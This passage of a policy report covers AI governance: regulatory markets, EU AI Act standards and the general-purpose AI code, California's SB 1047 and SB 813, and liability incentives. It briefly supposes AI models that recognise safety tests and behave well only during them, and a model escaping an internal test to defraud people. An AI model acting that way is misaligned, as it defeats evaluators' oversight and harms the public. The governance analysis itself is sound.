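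The model leaves out much of the difficulty. To take back a payment, the government must find out that a regulator missed something, which is the hardest task when the danger is a rare catastrophe. The model also assigns companies to regulators, so no company can choose a lenient one. Bova and colleagues expected that companies in a real market would probably pay more to regulators likely to judge them favourably, and they did not model collusion between companies and regulators. They also noted that large AI companies may plan ahead instead of imitating their peers. The results are therefore a good argument against bounties but weaker evidence that a regulatory market would succeed.

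Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a single government regulator that was equally good at catching unsafe companies. The government regulator did better on safety and eliminated unsafe behaviour wherever precautions were worthwhile. But it also slowed companies down where the risk was so low that society would gain from faster development. Private regulators did this less because they stopped investing where being thorough was unprofitable, and for this reason Bova and colleagues preferred the market.

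That preference depends on how much harm falls on outsiders. The basic model equates society's welfare with the companies' combined welfare. When Bova and colleagues added a large harm to the public, equal to a fifth of the benefit of having the new AI sooner, excessive regulation was no longer an important concern. The market's main advantage over a government regulator would then probably shrink as well. Under the model, direct public regulation may be better for catastrophic risks, provided the government can hire people as capable as those in the private sector, which Clark and Hadfield doubted.

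### Multistakeholder standards with public enforcement

Hadfield also contributed to another proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Its 24 contributors came from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, and not all of them endorsed every claim. Their definition of frontier AI included the condition that a model might be able to cause severe harm to the public. They thought that the models then in use did not appear to be that dangerous, but that the next generation could be.

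The proposal called for a multistakeholder process to write safety standards and revise them often. The process would include, at a minimum, experts in AI ethics and safety, AI researchers, academics and consumer representatives. AI companies would try out safety practices with universities and civil society groups, and the best of these practices could become national and international standards. Governments could later turn the standards into legal requirements.

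Anderljung and colleagues proposed that public authorities enforce the rules. They thought voluntary certification was useful for building expertise but would probably not be enough for frontier AI. A public authority could demand information, publicly name companies that broke the rules, fine them and, in serious cases, keep them out of the market. If the risks became large enough, a developer might need a government licence to release a frontier model, and perhaps to train one. The government would license AI companies directly, rather than licensing private regulators as it would in a regulatory market, so a developer could not escape a strict enforcer by hiring another.

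Their initial standards also avoid waiting for a catastrophe, because they concern what a developer does beforehand. A developer would test whether its model had dangerous abilities, such as helping a user design a weapon, and whether people could reliably control it. Outside experts would also examine the model, with enough access, time and money to do so properly, and would publish their findings or send them to a regulator. Depending on the results, the developer might release the model freely if it showed no sign of severe risk, watch it closely for a year or so if the risk was uncertain, or keep it off the market if the developer could not make the risk acceptable.

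This approach still relies on good tests, and Anderljung and colleagues wrote that tests were at an early stage in 2023. They warned that governments could lock in bad rules by acting too soon, burden small companies and hold back safety research. A public agency without enough experts could also come to depend on the companies for information and end up serving their interests. These risks are reasons to update the standards regularly and hire good staff, and they apply just as much to an agency that supervises private regulators.

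### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislators chose a more traditional approach in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut down models under their control. The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models.

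Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky. "Adaptability is critical", he wrote, and any effective framework had to keep pace with the technology.

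Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believed in oversight of very large corporations, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Newsom, however, agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe, said that safety protocols "must be adopted" and wanted clear, enforceable consequences for bad actors. He promised to work with the legislature on a solution that could include both legislation and regulation. The state also announced a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help it develop workable safeguards.

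Newsom's message demanded rules that could adapt and that rested on evidence about what AI systems could do. It did not mention private regulators, but its demands were compatible with a bill that gave more of the work to independent experts. The following April, Dean Ball proposed one such approach in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which names Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets among its largest sources of inspiration.

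## How quickly expert bodies have written AI standards, 2021 to 2026

The main argument for independent expert bodies is that they can keep pace with AI, which fits Newsom's call for adaptable rules. Senator McNerney wanted outside experts and academics to write California's standards because they could "nimbly adapt to evolving technology", according to the Senate staff analysis on GovBuddy. Fathom, his bill's sponsor, contrasted such bodies with "static regulatory regimes".

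A large European committee has been writing technical standards for the EU AI Act since 2021, but by October 2026 only one standard had legal effect. A much smaller group of independent experts wrote a European code of practice for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, in about ten months.

### Why an expert body might be faster

A bill usually needs hearings, votes in two chambers and a signature, and its opponents can stop it at any stage. An expert body can decide on its own to replace an outdated test. It can hire people who already know how to test AI models, and it has a narrow focus, while a legislature must also deal with taxes, schools and roads.

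Supporters also want the law to set a goal and leave the method open. Suppose a statute requires developers to show that a model gives no serious help to someone attacking a power grid, and an expert body decides which tests count as proof. If newer models learn to recognise a test and behave well only during it, the experts can replace it without new legislation. European product law has worked roughly like this since 1985. Legislators set "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to standards bodies, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman.

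In a regulatory market, several private regulators could also try different tests at once, whereas a single committee has to settle on one.

An expert body could be fast for these reasons, but FASB had specialist staff and a narrow remit and still took almost twenty years to settle how companies should account for stock options. Frequent changes also cost companies money, because they must redo tests and paperwork each time. TechNet told California's legislators that SB 813 would bring uncertainty to "a still-nascent industry".

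### The harmonised standards for the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC, private associations of Europe's national standards bodies, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards to support the AI Act's rules on "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The standards had to cover subjects such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and quality management.

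In the normal process for a European standard, a working group writes a draft, and the national standards bodies then open it to public comment and vote on it, a stage known as the enquiry. After the working group deals with the comments, the national bodies hold a second, formal vote. The standard brings a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed the published text and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

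The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed this deadline and a second one in August 2025. The second deadline was already unrealistic when the Commission set it in June 2025, because Euronews (2025) had reported in April that CEN and CENELEC did not expect to finish until 2026.

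The size of the job caused part of the delay. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, called JTC 21 one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and pointed out that the Act contains requirements with no precedent in international standards. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

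Yet the Commission's representatives told the same meeting that a shortage of technical expertise was largely to blame. Both explanations can be true, since a committee may have many members but few who can write a reproducible test for a neural network. This weakens the argument that expert bodies have specialists readily available. The people who understand AI best are in demand elsewhere, and most standards bodies rely on those people's employers to lend them.

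The committee also could not save time by adopting an existing standard. The Commission judged the obvious candidate, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable because its purpose and concept of risk differed from those of the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation choose its own objectives, while the Act aims to protect other people's health, safety and rights.

The drafts also had quality problems. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found faults in their level of technical detail, their scope and the way they fitted together. Under the review criteria, a standard's wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should give the same result when someone else repeats them. In December 2025 the drafters of the risk management standard were still working through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the text.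 Another team was rewriting the cybersecurity draft because the Commission had found it inadequate.

CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up their work on AI standards in autumn 2025. They first postponed new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to an earlier issue of the ETUC newsletter. In October they adopted the measures described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already active on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry stage, it could skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with the comments in the next edition. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

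EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to arrive. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes how it requires providers of high-risk AI to organise their governance, documentation and control of a system throughout its life. The public enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. A second Digital Policy Alert entry gives 14 October as the date the Commission's decision citing the standard took effect. The standard therefore gained legal effect almost nine months after the enquiry closed and about 41 months after the Commission's original request.

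The other standards have continued to fall behind schedule. In December 2025 the committee expected to open a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight to public comment on 23 January 2026. That draft now covers only logging, and iTeh's catalogue entry, *prEN 18229-1*, gives the date as 28 May. Finland's standards body took comments on the risk management draft from 10 May to 9 July 2026 (SFS, *prEN 18228*, 2026), while Germany's took them from 11 September to 11 November (DIN, 2026). Closing comments in November leaves very little time to publish the standard by the end of the year.

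JTC 21 has completed other work. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published documents and 35 in development. But some of the published documents do not give a company a presumption of conformity with the Act, including a standard on the skills of AI ethicists and technical reports on subjects such as environmental sustainability.

### How late standards delayed the Act

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, subject to a latest date, which would have let a private committee's progress help determine when a statute took effect. The legislators chose fixed dates instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the rules for uses such as hiring and policing from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 as the start for AI built into regulated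 products, such as medical devices. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original starting date.

The regulation cites late standards and the late creation of national authorities as reasons for the postponement, so JTC 21 was not solely responsible. The Act could in theory have gone ahead on time, because harmonised standards are voluntary and companies can show compliance in other ways, but legislators thought compliance would be too expensive for companies without standards or other guidance.

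The European Parliament and the national governments passed this amendment in less than eight months, less time than JTC 21 needed to get EN 18286 from the end of public comments to legal effect. The comparison favors the legislators, because changing a date is much easier than writing a cybersecurity standard. But the need for a legislative vote clearly did not delay the standards, since JTC 21 never needed one.

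The Commission can write its own technical rules, called "common specifications", when harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. It told the Ombudsman that it did not plan to use this power for the time being, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes changes to European standard-setting in general that the Commission proposed in October 2026. The changes would clarify when the Commission can use common specifications, set firmer deadlines and let other standards organisations contribute. The stated goal is to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. Compared with the six-year average, JTC 21's first standard was fairly quick, which suggests that much of the delay came from the normal pace of European consensus.

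### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The Commission used a different procedure for general-purpose models. The AI Act called for a code of practice by 2 May 2025 to help developers meet duties starting that August. The Commission's AI Office invited applications in July 2024 and appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups. It looked for chairs with expertise and no financial interests in AI developers.

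The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the one on how developers govern themselves. One of her vice-chairs was Markus Anderljung, who had led the 2023 proposal for multistakeholder standards with public enforcement.

Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting for the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 30 September 2024, including AI developers, academics, and representatives of civil society groups, authors and publishers. They could comment on the drafts but had no vote, and the chairs decided what to write. The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late.

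The text changed considerably between drafts. The first draft, an outline that left many details open, listed large-scale discrimination among the "systemic" risks (those serious enough to affect society as a whole) that developers of the most capable models would have to assess. The third draft moved illegal discrimination to a list of risks that developers need only consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested.

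Under the final code, these developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation. The chairs condensed the third draft's 16 safety and security commitments to 10.

Outside testing was another point of dispute. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, notes that the AI Act does not require third-party evaluations. The final code, however, calls for outside testing of the most capable models, except when a model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe enough, or when the developer looks for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

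Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that AI developers had received privileged access. The AI Office had openly arranged separate workshops between the developers and the chairs, explaining that the developers would have to apply the code. That is a sensible reason to consult them, but it gave them more chances than anyone else to argue for weaker commitments. Readers can see from the published drafts what changed, but not whether the chairs gave way to pressure or learned that something was unworkable.

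Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and find their own way to show that they do.

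The Commission and the member states approved the code as adequate on 1 August 2025, ten months after the opening meeting. Signatories can use it to show that they meet their duties, but it does not give them a presumption of conformity. The 2026 amendment describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and removes the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU. A harmonised standard for general-purpose models would carry more legal weight, but the Commission had not requested one by October 2026.

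A second code, on labelling AI-generated content, took about as long as the first. The Commission began work on it on 5 November 2025. Digital Watch's *EU publishes the final Code for labelling AI-generated content* reported the final version before the corresponding duties took effect on 2 August 2026, so the process took less than nine months.

### Why the code was faster

The chairs did not need agreement from dozens of national bodies, and the date when developers' duties would start put pressure on everyone. The chairs also had an easier drafting task than JTC 21. Most of the code describes what a developer must assess, decide and write down, while several of the harmonised standards must set out tests that different people can repeat with the same result.

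The difference in legal effect probably mattered too. The Commission has good reason to check each clause of a standard that brings a presumption of conformity. It could approve a looser code because it kept more freedom to decide that a signatory had broken the law. If this is right, legislators who give a private standard more legal force should expect it to take longer to write.

NIST's record in the United States supports the same conclusion. In January 2021 Congress gave it two years to develop the AI Risk Management Framework, which appeared in January 2023. On 30 October 2023 President Biden gave NIST 270 days to write a supplement on generative AI. NIST released a draft in April 2024, took public comments and published the final version on 26 July, the day it was due. Its staff decided which comments to accept, and both documents are voluntary.

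| Document | Who settled the text | Period | Time taken | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, on quality management | Consensus committee and national standards bodies | May 2023 to October 2026 | 41 months | Presumption of conformity |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | 13 independent experts | September 2024 to August 2025 | 10 months | Accepted way to show compliance, without a presumption |
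| NIST's AI framework | Agency staff | January 2021 to January 2023 | 25 months | None by itself |
| NIST's generative AI supplement | Agency staff | October 2023 to July 2024 | 9 months | None by itself |

In 2025 NIST began a pilot project to speed up the writing of private AI standards. Its staff collect ideas from the public, write a preliminary text called a "zero draft", and offer it to a private standards body. The first drafts covered subjects that included testing AI systems and documenting models and datasets. Starting from a complete text should spare a committee months of argument over an outline, but the committee can rewrite the draft and must still follow its own consensus procedure. No published evaluation appears to show how much time the method saves.

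### How much AI changes during the drafting

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it, and most of the tasks are in software.

At that rate, a ten-month process like the one for the EU code spans about 2.8 doublings (10 ÷ 3.6), and a three-year process spans ten. If the best model could complete one-hour tasks when drafting began, the best model ten months later could complete tasks of about seven hours. After three years, the best model could complete tasks of about 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the present rate will last three years.

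These figures measure how fast AI capabilities change, not how fast a standard becomes useless, which depends on the standard's content. Suppose a committee decides that a model needs special safeguards once it can complete a hacking task that would take a skilled person four hours. If the best models can complete one-hour tasks when the committee starts work, they will reach four-hour tasks after two doublings, or just over seven months. A committee that took ten months would publish its threshold after the leading models had passed it, and the standard would no longer distinguish the most dangerous of them from the rest.

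The committee could instead require every developer to test for hacking ability before each release, decide beforehand which results would stop the release, and let an outsider check the work. That requirement would make as much sense for a model that can work for 1,000 hours as for one that can work for one hour. A rule about keeping records, like much of EN 18286, goes out of date even more slowly.

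In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems by itself. CSIS wrote that the model had crossed a threshold that existing voluntary frameworks were not designed to anticipate. The EU code, then nine months old, already required developers to assess the risk of cyberattacks, so it didn't need to be amended to cover this danger.

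Durable rules are difficult to enforce because they leave the hardest decisions to someone else. If a standard only calls for suitable tests, a developer can choose an easy one, and an auditor will struggle to prove that the choice broke the rule. A standard that names the test is easier to enforce but needs frequent revision. A standard can combine the two approaches by putting the lasting duties in the main text and the tests in an annex that a smaller group can revise every few months.

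### First editions and revisions

Revisions should be quicker than a first edition because the body has already found experts, agreed on what words such as "risk" mean and decided how the parts fit together. In the long run, the time between revisions matters more than the time taken by the first edition. At METR's rate, a body that revised its tests every six months would face roughly threefold growth between editions. The growth would be about tenfold with yearly revisions and a thousandfold with a three-year cycle like that of the electrical code.

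There is very little evidence yet about revisions of AI standards. CEN and CENELEC have promised that, where a standard skips the formal vote, JTC 21 will start preparing the next edition immediately after publication. That work will include answering comments on the first edition. A new edition needs a new citation in the Official Journal to gain legal effect. That step took three months for EN 18286, so even an instant revision would take about three months to gain legal effect if the Commission worked at the same speed.

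The AI Act tells the AI Office to encourage the review and adaptation of codes of practice "as appropriate" but sets no timetable. So far the Commission has supplemented the code for general-purpose AI with guidance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published 15 months after the code, covers a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It interprets the wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a checklist. Such guidance can clarify the code without reopening negotiations with hundreds of participants, but it cannot add new duties.

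The code also leaves some of the updating to the companies. Each signatory that develops the most capable models must write its own safety framework and reassess it at least once a year. This may be the fastest way to introduce new tests, since a developer can change its framework as soon as its researchers find a problem. But the developer then writes much of the detail of its own rules, and the Commission needs enough expertise to notice when a revision weakens them.

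### What a shorter consensus process loses

According to the law firm CMS, several members of JTC 21 objected to the October 2025 fast track, warning that it could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

Suppose a hospital points out during the public enquiry that a draft's accuracy test misses errors affecting one group of patients. Under the normal procedure, the committee considers the comment, and national bodies can vote against the final text if they dislike the response. Under the fast track, the standard can appear with the flaw. If the Commission then cites the standard, companies using the flawed test get a presumption of conformity until the next edition. The Commission's review offers some protection, but officials who know the Act well may know less about hospitals than the hospital's staff do.

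A long process can also exclude people. The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests in standard-setting. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the length of the process and the cost of taking part were among the main obstacles these organisations faced. Its grants, which cover standards in every field, average €366,000 a year for the trade union confederation ETUC and €1.37 million for the consumer group ANEC. A large technology company can afford to send an engineer to meetings for five years. Paying more independent experts to work intensively for ten months could give other interests a better chance than a process that lasts years.

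Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. The Commission replied that, in a survey of JTC 21's experts, more than half were from civil society groups, public authorities or academia, or were independent. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. Some independents may be consultants with corporate clients, and Corporate Europe Observatory wanted them to name those clients.

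The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration, but the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

The Commission also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. It argued that the rules would exclude people who work for AI companies, and that the committee would lose expertise it badly needs. The Code of Practice suggests that an expert body can learn from the companies without letting their employees vote on the text. Its chairs had no financial stake in the developers, but they could question the developers' engineers and read their comments. Such a body still has to decide how much weight to give what the companies say.

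## California's 2025 proposal to protect certified AI from lawsuits

Dean Ball's April 2025 paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adapted Hadfield and Clark's proposal for licensed private regulators by making participation optional. An AI developer could stay under ordinary law or submit to a private regulator in return for protection from certain lawsuits. SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney had introduced in the California legislature a few weeks earlier, offered a similar exchange on more generous terms.

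Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, and later advised the White House on AI. He wrote that he had not drafted or reviewed any bill. Hadfield also supported SB 813. In *Private Governance*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, she said a voluntary scheme made sense as a first step because too few private regulators existed yet for her original, compulsory plan. She argued that protection from lawsuits would give companies a reason to seek out private regulators, which would help create a market for them.

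### Dean Ball's proposal

Under Ball's plan, a legislature would set up a commission of outside members, such as academics, and officials with relevant expertise. The commission would license technically credible private bodies that were independent of the AI industry. Each body would publish safety and security standards, certify the developers that met them, and audit those developers once a year.

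The proposal would protect certified developers when other people misuse their models. It would block tort claims against them, which are claims for compensation for a wrongful injury, including negligence. For example, if a criminal used a certified developer's model to write software that emptied thousands of bank accounts, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer.

A developer would lose the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent (far more careless than ordinary negligence requires). The protection would not cover the developer's own use of a model, so if a model escaped from an internal test and began defrauding people, the victims could sue. People could also still bring claims under civil rights and consumer protection statutes. Ball left out self-driving cars, drones and robots because he thought existing law handled them reasonably well.

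Ball's earlier essay *Putting private governance into action*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, proposed protecting certified developers from all tort liability in the state. The paper narrowed the protection to liability for misuse by others, which is easier to defend. Ball compared AI to the telephone network and the electricity grid. A fraudster's victims cannot sue the phone company, although a power company may have to pay if its badly maintained lines start a fire.

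The comparison is imperfect because a phone company only carries a fraudster's words, while an AI model may do much of the work of a cyberattack, and its developer can train it to refuse. Ball accepted that developers should bear some of the costs of misuse and wanted the certifiers' standards to make them do so.

Ball also objected that judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first real safety rules, in whatever order cases came to court. By his account, only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with about 85% under the federal programme that compensates people injured by vaccines. But that programme pays people in place of a lawsuit, and Ball's plan had no compensation fund.

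His most interesting complaint is that the threat of a lawsuit can discourage honesty. Suppose a developer discovers a danger that no outside researcher has noticed and that is unlikely to materialise but expensive to fix. If the developer discloses it publicly, a claimant can later show that the harm was foreseeable, so saying nothing is safer in court. A private regulator could require the developer to disclose the danger, but so could a statute that left the right to sue intact.

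Ball knew that developers might choose the most lenient certifier. If the commission found that a certifier had been negligent, it could revoke the certifier's licence, and every developer that relied on it would lose protection. A careful developer would therefore avoid a certifier with a bad reputation. Ball called revocation a blunt instrument, meant only for serious misconduct. It may be too blunt to use against a certifier that covered most frontier developers, because those that had done nothing wrong would lose their protection too.

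*Liability for misuse of models*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, proposed that certifiers and developers both bear more financial risk. A certifier would have to put up its own money before certifying anyone, since the prospect of losing future fees is a weaker deterrent than losing capital already paid in. The money could also help compensate victims. Developers would carry insurance and remain liable for the largest harms. Ball had suggested $500 million as a possible threshold above which the protection might weaken or end. The reply proposed roughly $50 million to $70 million instead, low enough to worry a developer.

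### How SB 813 would have worked

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their patients' records. On 26 March McNerney replaced the whole text. The replacement, California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025), proposed a new kind of private body called a multistakeholder regulatory organisation, or MRO.

An organisation that wanted to become an MRO would apply to the state's Attorney General with a plan. The plan had to explain how the organisation would:

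- audit AI models and applications, before and after their release;
- deal with particular dangers, namely cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, "malign persuasion", and models that act autonomously or escape their developer's control;
- make developers disclose risks and report incidents to it;
- decide how long a certificate lasts and which updates to a model require a new one;
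- protect whistleblowers at the companies it certified;
- deal with a developer that stopped complying after it had a certificate.

The Attorney General then had to decide whether the plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", after considering the applicant's staff, its methods, the part of the AI industry it meant to serve and its independence from that industry. The bill did not define acceptable risk or set a minimum level of independence. It also prohibited the Attorney General from modifying a plan, so an official who objected to only part of one had to accept it whole or refuse the application.

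Once designated, the MRO would carry out its plan and certify that developers had taken "heightened care" and followed best practices to prevent injury and property damage. It would withdraw certification from any model or application that no longer met its requirements. Each year it would report to the legislature and the Attorney General on what AI models could do, what risks it had seen, and whether the available tests and safeguards were adequate. It would have to keep its records for ten years.

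A designation lasted three years, after which the MRO could apply again. The Attorney General could revoke it earlier if the plan was materially misleading or inaccurate, the MRO systematically failed to follow it, the MRO lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or a model it had certified caused significant harm.

The ground for obsolete methods is a good idea that other certification laws could copy, because it treats falling behind the technology as a failure in itself. But the Attorney General would have needed enough expertise to recognise an obsolete test, and the bill provided no regular inspections. To show that it was still independent, each MRO would have audited its own board, resources and funding every year and sent the results to the Attorney General.

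The bill required less stakeholder involvement than the word "multistakeholder" suggests. An MRO had to report on the role of civil society representatives in its evaluations, but the bill did not reserve a seat or a vote for any group. The press release from State Senator Jerry McNerney's office announcing the bill, *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, described MROs as nonprofits with public standards, but the March text did not require nonprofit status or public standards.

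The bill's affirmative defence covered claims for personal injury and property damage, except those alleging intentional misconduct. It applied only if the model or application held an MRO's certification at the time of the injury.

A certificate was enough for the defence, even if the MRO's standard did not address the danger that caused the injury. Suppose an MRO tested a model thoroughly for help with cyberattacks but never considered medical advice. If the model later recommended a fatal dose of a drug, the certificate would still protect its developer. The European Union's presumption of conformity is narrower because it extends only to the legal requirements that the standard covers.

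### The Judiciary Committee's criticism

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the staff analysis for a hearing on 29 April, was one of the most detailed critiques the bill received. The committee's staff approved of having independent experts check whether developers follow good practice, but objected mainly to the protection from lawsuits. They suggested that the trust a certificate earns from customers and government buyers might be enough of a reward without it.

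They gave the example of a developer that gets its self-driving software certified and sells it to a company with a fleet of vehicles. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the vehicles on public streets anyway, and one of the vehicles kills a pedestrian. Under the March version, the pedestrian's family could not hold the developer or the fleet company liable. The MRO might lose its designation, but nobody would have to compensate the family.

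A lawyer for the family might argue that knowingly deploying dangerous vehicles was intentional misconduct, a term the bill did not define. The staff thought intent would be extremely hard to prove. They were surely right that the bill protected too many people, because anyone sued over a certified system could use the defence, including a business that had only bought the system. Ball's plan, by contrast, protected only developers, made an exception for recklessness, and did not apply to self-driving cars.

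The staff also worried that immunity with an exception for intent could discourage companies from looking for defects in certified systems. A company that investigated and found a defect would create evidence that it had known about the danger, which is a step towards proving intent. It would be safer in court if it never looked. This concern resembles Ball's complaint that ordinary liability can punish a developer for revealing what it knows.

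The staff compared SB 813 with SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the previous year. SB 1047 would have set a floor for safety and left companies liable if they did too little. The staff described SB 813 as a ceiling, since a developer would do enough to keep its certificate and have little reason to do more. They also expected MROs to lower their standards to attract clients, as critics of regulatory markets had warned.

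Fathom's sponsorship of the bill added to these concerns. Fathom told the staff that probably only a handful of organisations had the expertise to become an MRO, and that it was one of them. It might well have been qualified, having spent a year studying private governance. But it was asking legislators to create a valuable certificate that it might later issue, under a plan that the Attorney General could not modify. The March version did not stop a sponsor from applying, and it required the Attorney General to designate at least one MRO.

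### Supporters and opponents

At the hearing, Fathom and 21 individuals supported the bill, and seven organisations opposed it. Supporters told the committee that AI changes too unpredictably for ordinary agencies to regulate it easily. Fathom's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* (2025) announced an open letter whose signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

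That is an argument for expert standards, and it does not by itself justify immunity. The Consumer Attorneys of California attacked only the immunity.

Three civil society groups, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity, objected to both. They imagined an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. The developer would escape liability if the drone's software was certified and the developer had not intended to shoot the plane down. The developer would be protected even if the Attorney General had begun removing the MRO's designation, because the defence depended on whether the software was certified when the injury occurred.

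These groups also examined the bill's qualifying words. An MRO could mislead the Attorney General as long as it did not do so "materially", depart from its plan as long as it did not do so "systematically", and certify models that caused repeated harm as long as the harm was not "significant". Some qualifications are reasonable because they keep an MRO from losing its designation over a minor mistake, such as a typing error. But an MRO that broke its plan only once might have kept its designation even if the breach involved the model for which compliance mattered most. The groups wanted legislators to regulate AI directly, as they do other products that can cause substantial harm.

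Industry associations also opposed the bill, although it offered their members near-total immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that key terms, including "heightened care" and "significant harm", had no clear meaning, and that the Attorney General's office was not the right source of technical expertise. Like TechNet, it wanted industry to have a larger role. Member companies may also have doubted that the scheme would stay voluntary. The bill did not prevent a claimant from pointing out to a jury that a developer had never sought a certificate, so an MRO's standard could have become the measure of reasonable care for all developers.

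The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, liked the bill's voluntary design. In *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, it nevertheless warned legislators not to let organisations that were meant to be voluntary gain coercive power, as FINRA gradually had over brokers.

### What immunity does to a developer's incentives

An invented example can help assess the committee's claim that immunity weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose a developer's new model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and an extra precaution, such as another month of testing, would cost $2 million and cut that chance to 0.5%. The expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) would fall from $10 million to $5 million, so society as a whole would benefit from the precaution.

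The developer, however, cares about the part of the harm that it expects to pay for. That depends on how often injured people win in court. If they recover the full $1 billion whenever they win, the developer's calculation looks like this:

| Claimants' chance of winning | Expected liability without the precaution | Expected liability with it | Saving | Worth $2 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
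| 60% | $6 million | $3 million | $3 million | Yes |
| 30% | $3 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | No |
| 0% (immunity) | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |

The break-even point is 40%, where the saving is $2 million. A legal protection can therefore change the developer's decision without being absolute. In this example, cutting the claimants' chance of winning from 60% to 30% is enough. Raising that chance can also change the decision, which is one reason some scholars want to make it easier to sue. *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) argued for strict liability, under which a frontier developer would pay for the harm its model caused no matter how careful it had been. If claimants always won, the precaution would save the developer the full $5 million.

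In the table, claimants are equally likely to win whether or not the developer takes the precaution. In a real negligence case, the precaution would probably lower their odds, because the developer could tell the jury about the extra testing. Suppose claimants win 30% of cases against a developer that skipped the precaution but only 15% against one that took it. Expected liability would then fall from $3 million to $750,000, a saving of $2.25 million, and the precaution would be worth buying. Ordinary negligence law can therefore encourage care even when claimants seldom win, provided that courts distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Under complete immunity, the developer has no liability to reduce, so the precaution still saves it nothing.

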